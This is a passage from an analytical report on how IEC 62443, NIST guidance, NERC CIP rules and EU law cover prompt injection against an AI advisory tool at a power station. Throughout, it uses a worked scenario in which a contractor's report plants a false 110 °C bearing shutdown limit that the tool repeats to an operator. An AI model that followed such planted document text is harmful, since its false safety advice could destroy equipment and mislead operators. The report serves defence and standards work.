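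The guide's advice on managing change is more useful for the pump. CISA and its co-authors want engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff to review each change to an OT system, and managers to authorise it formally and document every decision. If a plant treats shutdown limits this way, a real increase from 95 °C to 110 °C would leave an approval record. An operator who found no such record would have good reason to reject the tool's answer. This works only if the record is easy to reach during a night shift and contractors cannot write to it. The guide also warns against buying systems that rely on an air gap or network divisions alone, because these can create a false sense of isolation.

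On 8 October 2026 the NSA published its own zero-trust guidance for OT. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the guidance is mainly for owners of national security systems and for military and defence industry networks, although the NSA says it also applies to defenders of other critical infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT brings new risks and attack surfaces, and that adversaries use AI to speed up their own attacks. Neither outlet reports any measure covering the text that an AI tool reads.

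Owners looking for later American guidance may need to search for "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to make this substitution in official communications, with no change in the technologies covered. The NSA used the new term on 16 October in the title of a guide to incident response during training and evaluation.

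## The industrial security standard IEC 62443

CISA and its partners left owners to work out how existing standards apply to AI in a plant. IEC 62443 is the main international security standard for industrial control systems, a series of documents for the companies that own, build and supply these systems. According to the trade magazine Food Engineering, the ISA99 committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) develops the series, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) reviews and adopts it at the same time. Unlike the government guidance, the series contains requirements that an assessor can check a product or a plant against.

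No part of IEC 62443 is about AI. Engineers wrote its requirements for controllers, workstations and networks, so the series helps the operator of pump A only as far as owners and assessors can apply those requirements to an AI advisory tool.

### Who must do what

A plant owner sets up and maintains a security programme under part 2-1. Integrators and other service providers, who design, install and maintain the control system, follow part 2-4. Product suppliers follow part 4-1 when they develop a component and part 4-2 for its technical features. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets technical requirements for the control system as a whole. It specifies which functions the system must have and lets integrators and suppliers choose how to implement them, so an owner can apply it to technology developed since 2013.

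If the plant buys an advisory tool, the vendor is the product supplier. If the plant's own engineers connect an open-weight model to the document archive, the owner is also the product supplier and should meet parts 4-1 and 4-2, though few owners would see themselves as suppliers.

It is also unclear whether the series covers the tool. ISASecure, a certification programme for the series, describes an industrial automation and control system as the personnel, hardware, software and policies that can "affect or influence" safe and reliable operation. An advisory tool fits this description, because the operator bases decisions partly on its answers. But the requirements in part 3-3 apply to the control system, which ISASecure treats as only one part of the industrial automation and control system. An owner could accept that the tool influences operation and still exempt it from every technical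 requirement, because it runs at level 4 and does not control anything.

Part 3-2 makes this choice the first step of the risk assessment. Under IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the plant's owner defines the "system under consideration", divides it into zones and conduits, and then assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each. If the owner draws the outer boundary around the control network, the assessment does not cover the tool, the archive or the contractor's email.

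### Zones, requirements and levels

A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. At the power station, the pump's controller and the operator display might form one zone, the historian a second, and the business network a third. One conduit carries temperature readings to the historian, and another carries them on to the advisory tool. Either could be the kind of one-way link that CISA prefers.

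Part 3-3 groups its requirements under seven foundational requirements:

- identifying and authenticating users
- controlling what they may do
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

SR 3.5, for example, is the fifth system requirement under the third heading, system integrity. Part 4-2 has matching requirements for individual components, with labels such as CR 3.5.

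The four security levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers an attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 covers an attacker with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation. The owner sets a target level for each zone, and the designer then lists the requirements for that level and checks the design against them.

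Prompt injection fits this scale badly. Whoever wrote the sentence in the March report needed only a word processor, but had to know that the bearing's shutdown limit mattered and that 110 °C would look believable. That combines a level 2 attacker's equipment with a level 3 attacker's knowledge, and any contractor who services the pump has both. Choosing a higher level would not help much, because input validation, the requirement closest to prompt injection, is identical at all four levels in part 4-2.

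### Seven requirements applied to pump A

The table compares what each requirement does on an ordinary reading with what a generous assessor might make of it.

| Requirement | What it stops | What a broad reading would add | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (SR 2.1) | A contractor's login changing the alarm limit in the controller | Only engineering documents may set a shutdown limit | A decision to leave the pump running, which needs no permission |
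| Control of mobile code (SR 2.4) | A script in the report that runs when the planner opens it | The tool accepts instructions only from approved authors | A false limit with no instruction attached |
| Protection from malicious code (SR 3.2) | A virus attached to the contractor's email | A scan for sentences addressed to AI systems | A false correction in ordinary engineering language |
| Software and information integrity (SR 3.4) | An intruder editing the manual in the archive | An alert when any document contradicts an approved limit | False claims about facts that have no approved record |
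| Input validation (SR 3.5) | A malformed or impossible sensor value | A check on retrieved text before the model reads it | Believable claims that the text alone cannot settle |
| Deterministic output (SR 3.6) | Unpredictable signals to equipment during an attack | The tool falls back to the approved procedure | An attack that nobody has detected |
| Restricted data flow (SR 5.1 to 5.4) | A connection from the tool's server to the controllers | A conduit that admits only approved documents | A false sentence inside an approved document |

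Authorisation does not prevent the harm in the pump example because the false advice persuades the operator to do nothing, which leaves no command to check or approve. The control system must check that a logged-in user may perform the requested operation. At level 4, part 3-3 also calls for dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the process. This would hamper a manipulated agent, but even when false advice to an operator leads to a command, both approvers may have read the same answer.

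Mobile code is a closer fit. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft European amendment to part 4-2, defines it as code or script from an external source that "can be executed without explicit installation by the recipient". Part 3-3 counts PDF among the relevant technologies, since a PDF file can contain scripts. The sentence in the March report came from an external source, needed no installation and changed what the software did. However, the draft's examples are JavaScript, shell scripts and other scripting languages, and an assessor would probably not count an English sentence as mobile code. An assessor who did would also have to count the legitimate instructions in the pump's manual as mobile code.

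Protection from malicious code covers viruses, worms, Trojans and spyware, whether they arrive by email, over the internet or on a USB drive. From level 2 up, the system must be able to check for them at every entry and exit point. An owner could add a scan for text addressed to AI systems at the same points. This scan would probably have caught the sentence in the March report, but it would miss a plain correction to the limit that didn't mention AI.

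Software and information integrity means detecting, recording, reporting and protecting against unauthorised changes. A hash check would reveal an intruder's change from 95 to 110 in the archived manual, but it would not flag the March report, which the planner had permission to file. The planned new edition of part 1-1, the overview of the series, also emphasises authorisation. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, quotes its definition of security as freedom from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. The power station had authorised every step that took place on its own network.

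The broad reading of SR 3.4 is the most useful in the table. It treats the approved limit itself as the protected information, wherever someone restates it. If a document gives a different limit, the system treats it as an attempted change and reports it to an engineer. This would catch an injected instruction, a forged table or a typing error, and a genuine revision would need only a short review by the engineer. The plant needs a register of approved limits, and the register would have to cover more than limits to catch the claim that pump A had a new bearing.

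### Input validation

SR 3.5 requires the control system to check the syntax and content of any input that it uses to control the process or that directly affects what it does. Part 4-2 requires components to make similar checks, including on data that arrives through external interfaces. Typical checks look for values outside a permitted range, invalid characters, incomplete data and data too long for the memory set aside for it.

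The supporting guidance in part 4-2 comes close to describing prompt injection. It recommends screening whatever the software passes to an interpreter, so that the interpreter does not treat data as commands, and gives SQL injection as an example of this problem. An interpreter normally means a program that runs code in a particular language. A language model in effect does this for English, so the recommendation could plausibly be applied to an advisory tool.

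The main obstacle is that the effect must be direct. A temperature reading directly affects the controller that acts on it. The March report affects only the tool's answer, and the operator decides what to do with it. If "the system" means the control system, as it does in part 3-3, the report probably falls outside the requirement because its effect on the system depends on the operator's decision.

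Part 4-2 gives a different result if the assessor treats the advisory tool as the component. The report enters the tool through an external interface and changes its output without anyone intervening. CR 3.5 then applies if giving an answer counts as an action of the component. For software that only gives answers, it is hard to see what else would count. An owner who wants input validation to cover injection should therefore ask the vendor to meet CR 3.5 for the tool itself, and state in the contract that retrieved documents are inputs.

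That settles who has to check the report, but not how. MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of defences for industrial systems, links SR 3.5 to checking that inputs have the right format and that values lie within intended operating ranges. Unlike a valve position, a service report has no set format or range, though a program could pick out any figure presented as a bearing limit and compare it with the approved one. The guidance in part 4-2 excludes some human errors, such as a valid number that is out of range. The requirement would then cover a deliberate falsification but not a contractor's typing error, although the program would receive the same value, 110, in both cases.

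Some claims cannot be checked from their text. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) sorted 209 commands for industrial controllers by the evidence needed to judge them. Thirty-five commands asked for an out-of-range value, and a checker that knew the permitted range could judge them from the text. Ten included a claim that someone had approved the action, and the text showed only that the claim had been made. The researchers wrote the commands themselves, so the counts are weak evidence about real plants, but the distinction does not depend on them. A report that engineering approved 110 °C reads the same whether or not engineering did, so it can be checked only against the approval record.

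Suppliers can also meet the requirement without testing any text. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains Linux software for industrial products, marks CR 3.5 as met in its published assessment against part 4-2. The evidence is a fuzzing test in which an outside assessor sent the software malformed traffic in four network protocols. This is sensible evidence for an operating system, but it would not show how an advisory tool built on top of it handles service reports. Even if CR 3.5 is marked as met, the tool's owner has to ask which inputs the assessor tested.

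Part 3-3 allows a tool that cannot validate prose to rely on compensating countermeasures, in which another part of the system supplies the function the tool lacks. IEC expects the designers to document these countermeasures. The approved limit shown beside the live temperature on the operator display could serve as one, although the tool itself would remain as easy to deceive.

### Fallback states and messages from outside

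SR 3.6, "deterministic output", covers the signals that a control system sends to equipment. It does not require software to answer the same question the same way each time. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the signals must go to a state chosen in advance. They can switch off, hold the last good value or take a fixed value. The requirement would not take effect at pump A, because the controller there works normally throughout. Even if it did, holding the last value would keep the pump running.

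The idea is still worth borrowing for the advisory tool. If software detects that a retrieved document contradicts an approved limit, the tool could stop composing an answer and display the approved procedure. Part 3-3 makes this easier to justify because it accepts that security measures may temporarily interrupt non-essential functions, though they should not interrupt essential ones, including emergency procedures. An owner who classifies the tool as non-essential from the start can let staff switch it off as soon as they suspect an attack. That classification will be harder to defend once operators have stopped using the paper manuals.

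Restricted data flow includes separating networks, protecting zone boundaries and partitioning applications. It also includes SR 5.3, on general-purpose communication between people, which lets an owner keep outside email and similar messages out of the control system. The contractor's report arrived by email on the business network, where staff need email. If the owner moved the tool into the control zone, a planner would carry the report in as a file, and the restriction on messages would not apply to it.

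### Whether zones keep the risk small

Some practitioners think that zones largely solve the problem. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says that plants that follow the series "should have little risk from embedded AI" because zones and conduits allow only the communication that the owner has explicitly permitted. Embedded AI therefore can't communicate outside its zone unless the owner has allowed it.

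This argument is sound for several dangers. A zone boundary would stop an AI feature in control software from sending plant data to the vendor's cloud service, and would stop staff from pasting that data into a public chatbot on a control-room workstation. It would have blocked the second half of EchoLeak, which needed a connection to an outside address. It also limits a manipulated agent to the equipment it can already reach, but it does not block commands within the same zone.

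Reynolds's article also addresses a somewhat different question, since it is mostly about AI features inside control software, where a manufacturer's data goes and who can access it. If such a feature reads only measurements from its own zone, few outsiders can write anything into its input, and his conclusion is nearly right. The exceptions are alarm comments, sensor labels and log entries, which can reach the model without crossing a zone boundary.

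Reynolds's "little risk" is too strong for a tool that has to read outside documents, because injected text travels over permitted paths. The plant's owner had asked for the March report, allowed the email that brought it and given the tool access to the archive. A rule that blocked everything not explicitly allowed would therefore have let the report through at each stage. The last step, from the screen to the operator, is not a network connection, so such a rule would not apply to it.

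The reply applies less strongly to a tool whose conduit admits only data in a fixed form, such as GE Vernova's control-logic table without its free-text descriptions. Zones are also still useful, because they limit an attacker who has deceived the tool to deceiving people.

Much of the disagreement is about how an owner specifies a conduit. Owners normally specify one by address, protocol and direction, because firewalls can enforce those. They could also specify whose documents may pass, of which types, and for what purpose. For example, the tool might read contractors' reports for a pump's history but take shutdown limits only from approved procedures. That rule would have stopped the attack on pump A and fits the intent of Reynolds' argument, but a firewall cannot enforce it.

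The other specialists in the Food Engineering article also focus on access and traffic. Matt Malone of Yokogawa suggests alerts for large data transfers, which a four-page report would not trigger. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation recommends watching for unexpected changes to settings and process variables, even by legitimate accounts, but the attack on pump A changes neither. Mike Carr of Xona Systems wants AI tools isolated from production equipment and a person to approve any change they recommend. The pump tool is already isolated, and it recommends no change. The article cites an IBM study in which 97% of the organisations that reported AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. A plant should fix those controls first, but doing so would not solve the problem of the March report.

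### Threat modelling and testing in part 4-1

Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop products. *Security Lifecycles*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), lists threat modelling, layered defences, secure coding, testing and security updates among the elements of Part 4-1. In threat modelling, developers trace how data enters and moves through a product, mark where it passes from a less trusted user or component to a more trusted one, and work out what an attacker could do at each point.

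Threat modelling is probably the best place in the series to deal with prompt injection, because it can cover more than code and the inputs that directly control a process. A vendor who did it thoroughly for the pump tool would mark the archive as an entry point and list contractors, staff and devices among those that can write to it. But if the vendor thought only about networks, they might set the trust boundary at the plant's firewall and treat everything in the archive as safe. An assessor would be shown a threat model in either case, so the owner should ask to see where the vendor set the trust boundary.

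Threats missing from the threat model tend to go untested, because the tests are based on the threats it lists. General security tests are unlikely to catch prompt injection. Fuzzing looks for crashes and other failures caused by malformed data, whereas an injected sentence is correct English in a valid file. The vendor needs a separate red-team test that places false limits in realistic reports.

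The results of such a test are also harder to use than those of an ordinary security test. Belliardi, the secretary of TC 65, the IEC committee responsible for the series, argues in a personal capacity that machine learning undermines several assumptions of conventional industrial security. The same input can produce different outputs, engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and a supplier may have to retrain a model instead of patching a component. For the pump, this means that one correct answer about the bearing proves little. The vendor has to repeat the test many times and report how often the attack succeeds, and the owner has to decide what rate is tolerable for a shutdown limit.

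The same difficulty affects repairs. CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-1 keeps defect management in the development process. A supplier can rerun the original attack to show that a patch for an ordinary flaw works, but after a prompt injection this shows only that the tool now resists that wording.

### What the committees are working on

As of May 2026, Belliardi listed no part of IEC 62443 devoted to AI, either among recent publications or work in progress. He holds that AI in manufacturing has to meet the current security and safety standards in the meantime. Similarly, ISA (2025) announced a position paper on industrial AI that presents IEC 62443 as a framework for keeping AI systems secure and reliable.

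TC 65 is working on AI outside the security series. An ad hoc group on AI in industrial automation has 22 members, compared with 185 in the working group that writes that series. Another working group is preparing IEC 63718, on industrial agents and multi-agent systems. Five parts are planned, four of which were still in preparation in May. An advisory tool is not an agent, so even a strong standard for agents might not cover it. A joint group with the committee for general AI standards is drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a three-part standard on AI and functional safety.

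Belliardi considers security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind. He says that tests, evaluations, logging and the role of humans, among other things, still need standards. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation takes the opposite view in the Food Engineering article, saying that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed". Coffey's view holds up well for asset inventories, logins and network monitoring, but poorly for input validation, because existing checks assume that software can tell a valid input from an invalid one.

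The committee addressed the industrial internet of things, meaning plant devices that connect to outside services, by issuing a specification rather than rewriting the whole series (IEC, 2025). The specification maps the technology's problems to the relevant parts of the series, allows for virtual as well as physical zones, and feeds into future revisions. A similar document for AI could state whether retrieved text counts as an input under SR 3.5 and whether an instruction to a model counts as mobile code. IEC withdraws specifications of this type after four years, so the committee could publish early and correct its mistakes later.

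The revisions already in progress offer a more direct route. In the second edition of part 3-3, the committee could extend input validation to information that reaches the process through an operator. In Europe, CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2 changes CR 3.5 and adds a method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for the requirements. AI does not appear in any of its clause headings. The committee received the results of the public enquiry in June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in August 2027, so there may still be time to add hostile documents to the tests for products that contain a language model.

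## NIST guidance and North American grid rules

American owners have a free alternative to IEC 62443 in NIST SP 800-82, a guide to OT security that covers much of the same ground. Companies that run power stations and transmission lines may also have to follow the binding Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The owner has to decide whether the guide or the standards apply to an advisory tool before either can help the operator of pump A.

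### The OT guide and its overlay

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Revision 3 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, September 2023), describes common types of OT, their weaknesses and the usual countermeasures. NIST wrote it under a law on federal information security, and private companies may use it voluntarily.

The guide defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The bearing's sensor and controller clearly qualify. An advisory tool doesn't interact with the environment or manage devices that do, so the guide covers it only if the owner chooses to apply it.

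Revision 3 has no heading on AI in its main chapters, and its reference list includes none of NIST's AI publications. Timing partly explains this, since Greshake and colleagues had described indirect injection only that year.

The most detailed part of the guide is its overlay, which adapts general security controls to OT. The controls come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), NIST's catalogue for information systems of every kind. An organisation rates each system as low, moderate or high impact and starts from the list of controls for that rating, called a baseline. The overlay goes through the controls one by one. For some it adds a comment on OT or changes the baseline, and for many it adds nothing.

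Vulnerability scanning shows why OT needs its own version. Stouffer and colleagues note that a plant may have to stop production before an active scan, so they advise owners to scan during planned outages where possible. Owners can also scan a replica of the system, a substitute they call a compensating control. They suggest such controls wherever OT equipment cannot support the original measure.

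Several entries in the overlay have some bearing on the pump tool.

| Control | What the overlay adds for OT | Relevance to the pump tool |
|---|---|---|
| Security categorisation (RA-2) | Owners can use hazard analyses and safety assessments to set the impact level | A hazard analysis that lists a seized bearing is a reason to rate the tool higher |
| Discoverable information (RA-5 (4)) | Owners may need to watch forums, blogs and contractors' websites for technical details of their systems | A contractor's website might reveal which language model the plant uses |
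| Data ownership (SA-4 (12)) | Owners settle who owns plant data before they share it with a vendor, at all three impact levels | It limits what a contractor can do with the plant's data, but not what the contractor sends back |
| Developer testing (SA-11) | No comment | The owner has to work out how to test the tool with hostile service reports |
| Insider threat programme (PM-12) | No comment | The owner has to decide whether the programme covers a contractor's employees |

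The general version of a control still applies where the overlay does not comment on it. But a plant engineer who reads only the overlay will find nothing to suggest that a service report could be an attack.

### What SI-10 asks

SI-10, on information input validation, is the control closest to prompt injection. It requires the organisation to decide which inputs need checking and then check that they are valid. NIST's example is a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 and should reject 387 or a string of letters. NIST's advice on screening input before it reaches an interpreter is nearly the same as that in IEC 62443.

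The first step makes SI-10 easier to apply to an advisory tool than the IEC requirement. Under IEC 62443, an assessor has to decide whether the March report directly affects the control system, whereas SI-10 lets the owner list retrieved documents among the inputs to be checked. But if the owner leaves them off the list, a tool that validates only the operator's question would still satisfy the control on paper.

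NIST's general baselines include SI-10 for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones. If an owner rates the pump tool as low impact because it cannot control anything, the baseline does not require checks on its inputs. The rating should reflect what happens if the operator believes a wrong answer, so the hazard analysis is a better basis for it than the tool's network permissions.

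NIST lists six optional additions to SI-10, none of which is in the general baselines. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This restriction would let the March report through if the owner treated the contractor as a trusted source for everything. It would work better combined with the rule suggested for conduits, that the tool takes shutdown limits only from approved procedures.

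Another addition is about preventing injection from untrusted data. NIST suggests parameterised interfaces, the remedy for SQL injection, or output escaping, which marks special characters so that an interpreter doesn't act on them. Neither works for a language model reading prose, for the reasons David C gives. A developer who implements this addition as written may therefore protect the tool's database but not the model.

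The addition on manual override is useful because it lets authorised people bypass a validation check and requires a record whenever they do. Suppose the plant's software blocks any document that contradicts the approved limit of 95 °C. If engineers later raise the limit for good reasons, the software will also block the new data sheet until someone updates the register. An override lets a named engineer release the sheet, and the record shows who accepted the new figure. The night-shift operator should not have this power, because an operator who believed the tool's answer would have reason to use it.

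### The September 2026 draft

NIST began revising the guide in January 2026. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on technologies in OT, including AI, machine learning, digital twins, cloud services, 5G and zero trust. It asked readers to say by 23 February which of these the new edition should highlight.

NIST published the draft of Revision 4 on 21 September and is taking comments until 30 November. According to the announcement, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the new edition covers more sectors, including water, food and agriculture, freight rail and ships. It follows the structure of version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk, and has more material on asset management, network monitoring and zero trust.

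AI does not appear in this list. The January proposal included cloud services, zero trust, AI, machine learning, digital twins and 5G, but of these the announcement mentions only cloud services and zero trust. The list is a summary, so the draft may still discuss AI under another heading, such as monitoring. The announcement does not show whether the draft mentions language models or prompt injection, but the omission of AI suggests that NIST does not regard it as one of the main changes.

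The overlay may also have moved out of Appendix F. In January, NIST proposed publishing it separately, and the announcement describes Appendix F as a discussion of NIST's Risk Management Framework. If the overlay is now a separate document, a comment on the guide may not be enough to change how SI-10 applies to OT. The most useful change to the overlay's SI-10 guidance would be a short note that text retrieved for a language model counts as an input.

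Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece on the draft, argues that owners should test security products against realistic failures before buying them. One proposed test shows operators inconsistent data on a display and measures how quickly they recognise that it is misleading. An owner could add this to a red-team test of the advisory tool by simulating a bearing alarm and recording whether the operator opens the manual.

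The piece proposes independent equipment that can block unauthorised actions by AI agents that can write to plant controls. This would not help at pump A, because the operator is authorised to leave the pump running.

### NIST's documents on AI security

NIST covers prompt injection in a separate set of publications. The most developed is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST last updated in March 2025. Unlike the OT guide, the taxonomy covers indirect injection at length. It sorts these attacks by whether they aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its answers or extract private information. The false bearing limit belongs in the second group.

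According to NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, current defences do not give full protection, and designers can assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. That is a better starting point for the pump tool than anything in Revision 3. But AI 100-2 classifies attacks and defences for AI systems in general. It has no baselines and gives no guidance on which documents a plant owner should distrust or what an operator should do during an alarm.

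The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is closer to practical guidance. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. National Law Review reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow. The Profile is for organisations adopting AI of any kind, so a power station would have to adapt it.

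More than 6,500 people contributed to the draft through NIST's online community and workshops, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reactions were mixed, and Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, told the site that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools. Advisory tools can have this structure, for example if one model summarises each service report for the index and a second model answers from the summaries. Like the lessons that a model wrote from the plant journal in Joo and Kim's experiment, a summary could repeat a false limit without the wording that revealed the attack. A check placed only in front of the second model would then be too late to catch that wording.

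NIST is also writing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems, called COSAiS. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The assistant overlay would cover the pump tool. In *Comment & Save the Date Now! NIST Cyber AI Profile Preliminary Draft*, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) promised an update on the overlays at a workshop in January 2026.

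The two sets of documents have little explicit connection. Revision 3 cites none of the AI documents, most of which came later. The announcement of Revision 4 mentions the Cybersecurity Framework, the Risk Management Framework and a report on enterprise risk, but not AI 100-2, the Profile or the AI overlays.

They do share a structure, however. Revision 4 and the Profile both follow version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, and the OT and AI overlays both adapt SP 800-53. An owner could therefore compare the two overlays' entries for SI-10. The AI entry should cover which text can mislead a model, and the OT entry what a plant can safely do when validation fails. Nobody has written a combined entry, which would have to cover, for example, whether the tool should refuse to answer during an alarm or show the approved procedure. A large utility could write its own, but a small one would probably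 need NIST to do it.

NIST's incident-response plans may help more with the pump case than either overlay. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a report, IR 8621, on a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to extend its incident-handling guide, SP 800-61, to AI systems. One part would cover security incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

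A false limit is a security incident if injection caused it and a malfunction if hallucination did, so an investigator at the power station would need the full prompt to know which part to use. NIST is also considering changes to its guidance on logs. According to MeriTalk, they could cover provenance, a record of where data came from and who could have changed it.

The road map already uses "super intelligence" for AI, following the executive order of 29 September. The draft of Revision 4 came out eight days before the order, so the final edition may use a different term for AI than the draft does.

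### Which systems the grid rules cover

Unlike NIST's guides, NERC's standards are mandatory for companies. NERC is a non-profit body that writes reliability rules for the bulk power system, the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the rules, and violations can cost an owner more than $1 million a day. The standards also apply in much of Canada.

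NERC's grid rules leave out many of the plants that use advisory tools. Water works, factories and most local distribution networks are outside NERC's remit. A power station is generally covered if it connects at 100 kilovolts or more and has either one generator rated above 20 megavolt-amperes or several that total more than 75. At American nuclear plants such as Diablo Canyon, systems covered by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own cyber security rule are exempt.

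CIP-002 determines which computers the other CIP standards protect. The owner first looks for "BES Cyber Assets", where BES stands for bulk electric system. Under NERC's glossary, a device qualifies if its misuse, failure or poor performance would harm equipment within 15 minutes, and if losing that equipment when it is needed would affect the reliable operation of the grid.

The 15 minutes start when the device works incorrectly or fails to work when needed, not when the attacker gets in, so the four months between the March report and the July alarm are irrelevant. The owner also has to ignore backup equipment. Even if pump B had been working, the owner could not have used it to argue that losing pump A would do no harm.

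The owner then groups the devices into systems and rates each system's impact as high, medium or low. The high rating is for major control centres. If a power station has at least 1,500 megawatts of capacity, its systems can be rated medium, but only if they are shared and could affect 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. Most smaller stations have only low-impact systems, for which the owner does not have to keep an itemised list. If the invented power station is small, the advisory tool could be within the rules without appearing in any inventory.

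### The fifteen-minute test applied to advice

An advisory tool cannot harm equipment directly, so the result of an attack depends on which false claim the attacker chooses and what a person does after reading the tool's answer.

| False or missing information | What happens in the next 15 minutes | Would this attack meet the time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A's shutdown limit is 110 °C | The bearing warms from 96 °C to about 99 °C and the pump keeps running | No, unless the bearing seizes early |
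| Pump A's shutdown limit is 65 °C | The operator stops a healthy pump and the station cuts its output | Yes, if the operator believes it |
| Pump A has a new bearing | Nothing changes for months | No |
| CAISO's tool fails to flag a faulty outage card | Nothing changes until the outage begins, usually days or weeks later | No |
| GE Vernova's assistant leaves out a possible cause of a trip | The turbine is already off, and the search for the cause takes longer | Probably not |

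The attack in the original example would therefore probably not meet the test, even though it could destroy the pump. NERC designed the test around sudden disturbances because the grid has to balance supply and demand moment to moment. When a bearing takes an hour to fail, the owner still has a problem, but grid operators have more time to bring in other generators.

The 65 °C attack is the difficult case. Under CIP-002, the test is what misuse of the device would do, so one kind of misuse that meets both conditions is enough. If the operator stopped pump A because of the tool's answer, the station would lose output within minutes. An owner could still object that the operator caused the loss, and that an experienced operator would not believe such a low limit. The loss of output may also be too small to affect the grid.

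The objection about the operator would also exempt alarm screens, which don't act on equipment either. Yet the guidance NERC published with CIP-002 lists situational awareness, including monitoring and alarms, among the functions that owners should consider. NERC evidently accepts that a system can affect the grid through the information it gives people.

An advisory tool still differs from an alarm screen, because operators can look up a shutdown limit in the manual but cannot run the station without alarms. An owner who keeps the tool optional, and has operators take limits only from approved procedures, has a good case for excluding it under CIP-002. That case weakens as operators come to rely on the tool. A tool that maintenance planners use in the office would almost certainly be excluded, while one that operators consult during alarms could reasonably be included or excluded. Most owners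 will probably exclude both, since including them takes a lot of work and the standard does not mention advice.

### What coverage would change

If the tool did count as a medium- or high-impact system, the owner would have to control who can log in, install security patches, guard against malicious code, and record changes to the software. Vendors would have to help the owner verify that updates are genuine. These measures would make it harder to break into the tool's server. None of them involves reading a service report, so the sentence about 110 °C would still reach the model.

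The tool also comes into scope if its owner moves it inside the protected network of a medium- or high-impact system, where every device has to meet many of the same requirements, whatever its own effect on the grid. This gives owners a reason to keep advisory tools on the business network. CISA and its partners would approve of the separation, but contractors' emails arrive on the business network, and the CIP standards barely apply there.

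Another CIP standard requires owners to protect sensitive information about the covered systems, such as network diagrams, from disclosure wherever they store it. An owner who added those diagrams to the tool's index would have to restrict access to them. The standard does not require the owner to check whether the other documents in the index are true.

Leaving the tool out also limits what NERC and other owners learn, because the reporting rules apply to attacks on the covered systems and their protective boundaries. If someone planted false limits in reports for several power stations, the owners might not have to report it, even after one of them found the planted sentence. The other stations might then keep the same contractor's template in their indexes.

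TOP-010, an operating standard rather than part of the CIP series, is the NERC rule that comes closest to addressing falsified information. It requires transmission operators to have a procedure for dealing with poor-quality data in real-time monitoring and poor-quality analysis in their assessments of the grid. It therefore covers whether information is good enough to act on, which is also the right question to ask about an advisory tool's output. But the standard was written with measurements and network calculations in mind, and it applies to organisations that run the grid, such as CAISO, not to a power station asking an advisory tool about its own pump.

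NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations creates no obligations, and much of NERC's other work on AI concerns the electricity that data centres use. The industry could settle the scope question without a new standard, because NERC can endorse implementation guidance that shows owners an acceptable way to comply. That guidance could apply the 15-minute test to an advisory tool in a control room, using one false answer that delays a shutdown and another that causes one.

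## European law and the ETSI baseline

NERC's rules cover only the electric grid, but the EU's AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 Directive can apply to waterworks as well as power stations, and to tools on the business network as well as controllers. None mentions prompt injection by name, so owners and vendors have to work out whether a more general duty covers it.

| Law | Who has the duty | Requirement closest to injection | Applies from |
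|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Resist attempts to alter the system's outputs | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a product that contains software | Protect data and commands from unauthorised manipulation | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 Directive | The plant's owner | Manage security risks from suppliers and from the systems it buys | October 2024, through national laws |

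### The safety-component test

The AI Act's definition of AI systems includes software that generates recommendations, so it covers the tool that advised on pump A. But the duty to resist attacks applies only to high-risk systems. Under Annex III of the Act, AI is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure, but factories are not listed. According to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, these infrastructure uses are high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

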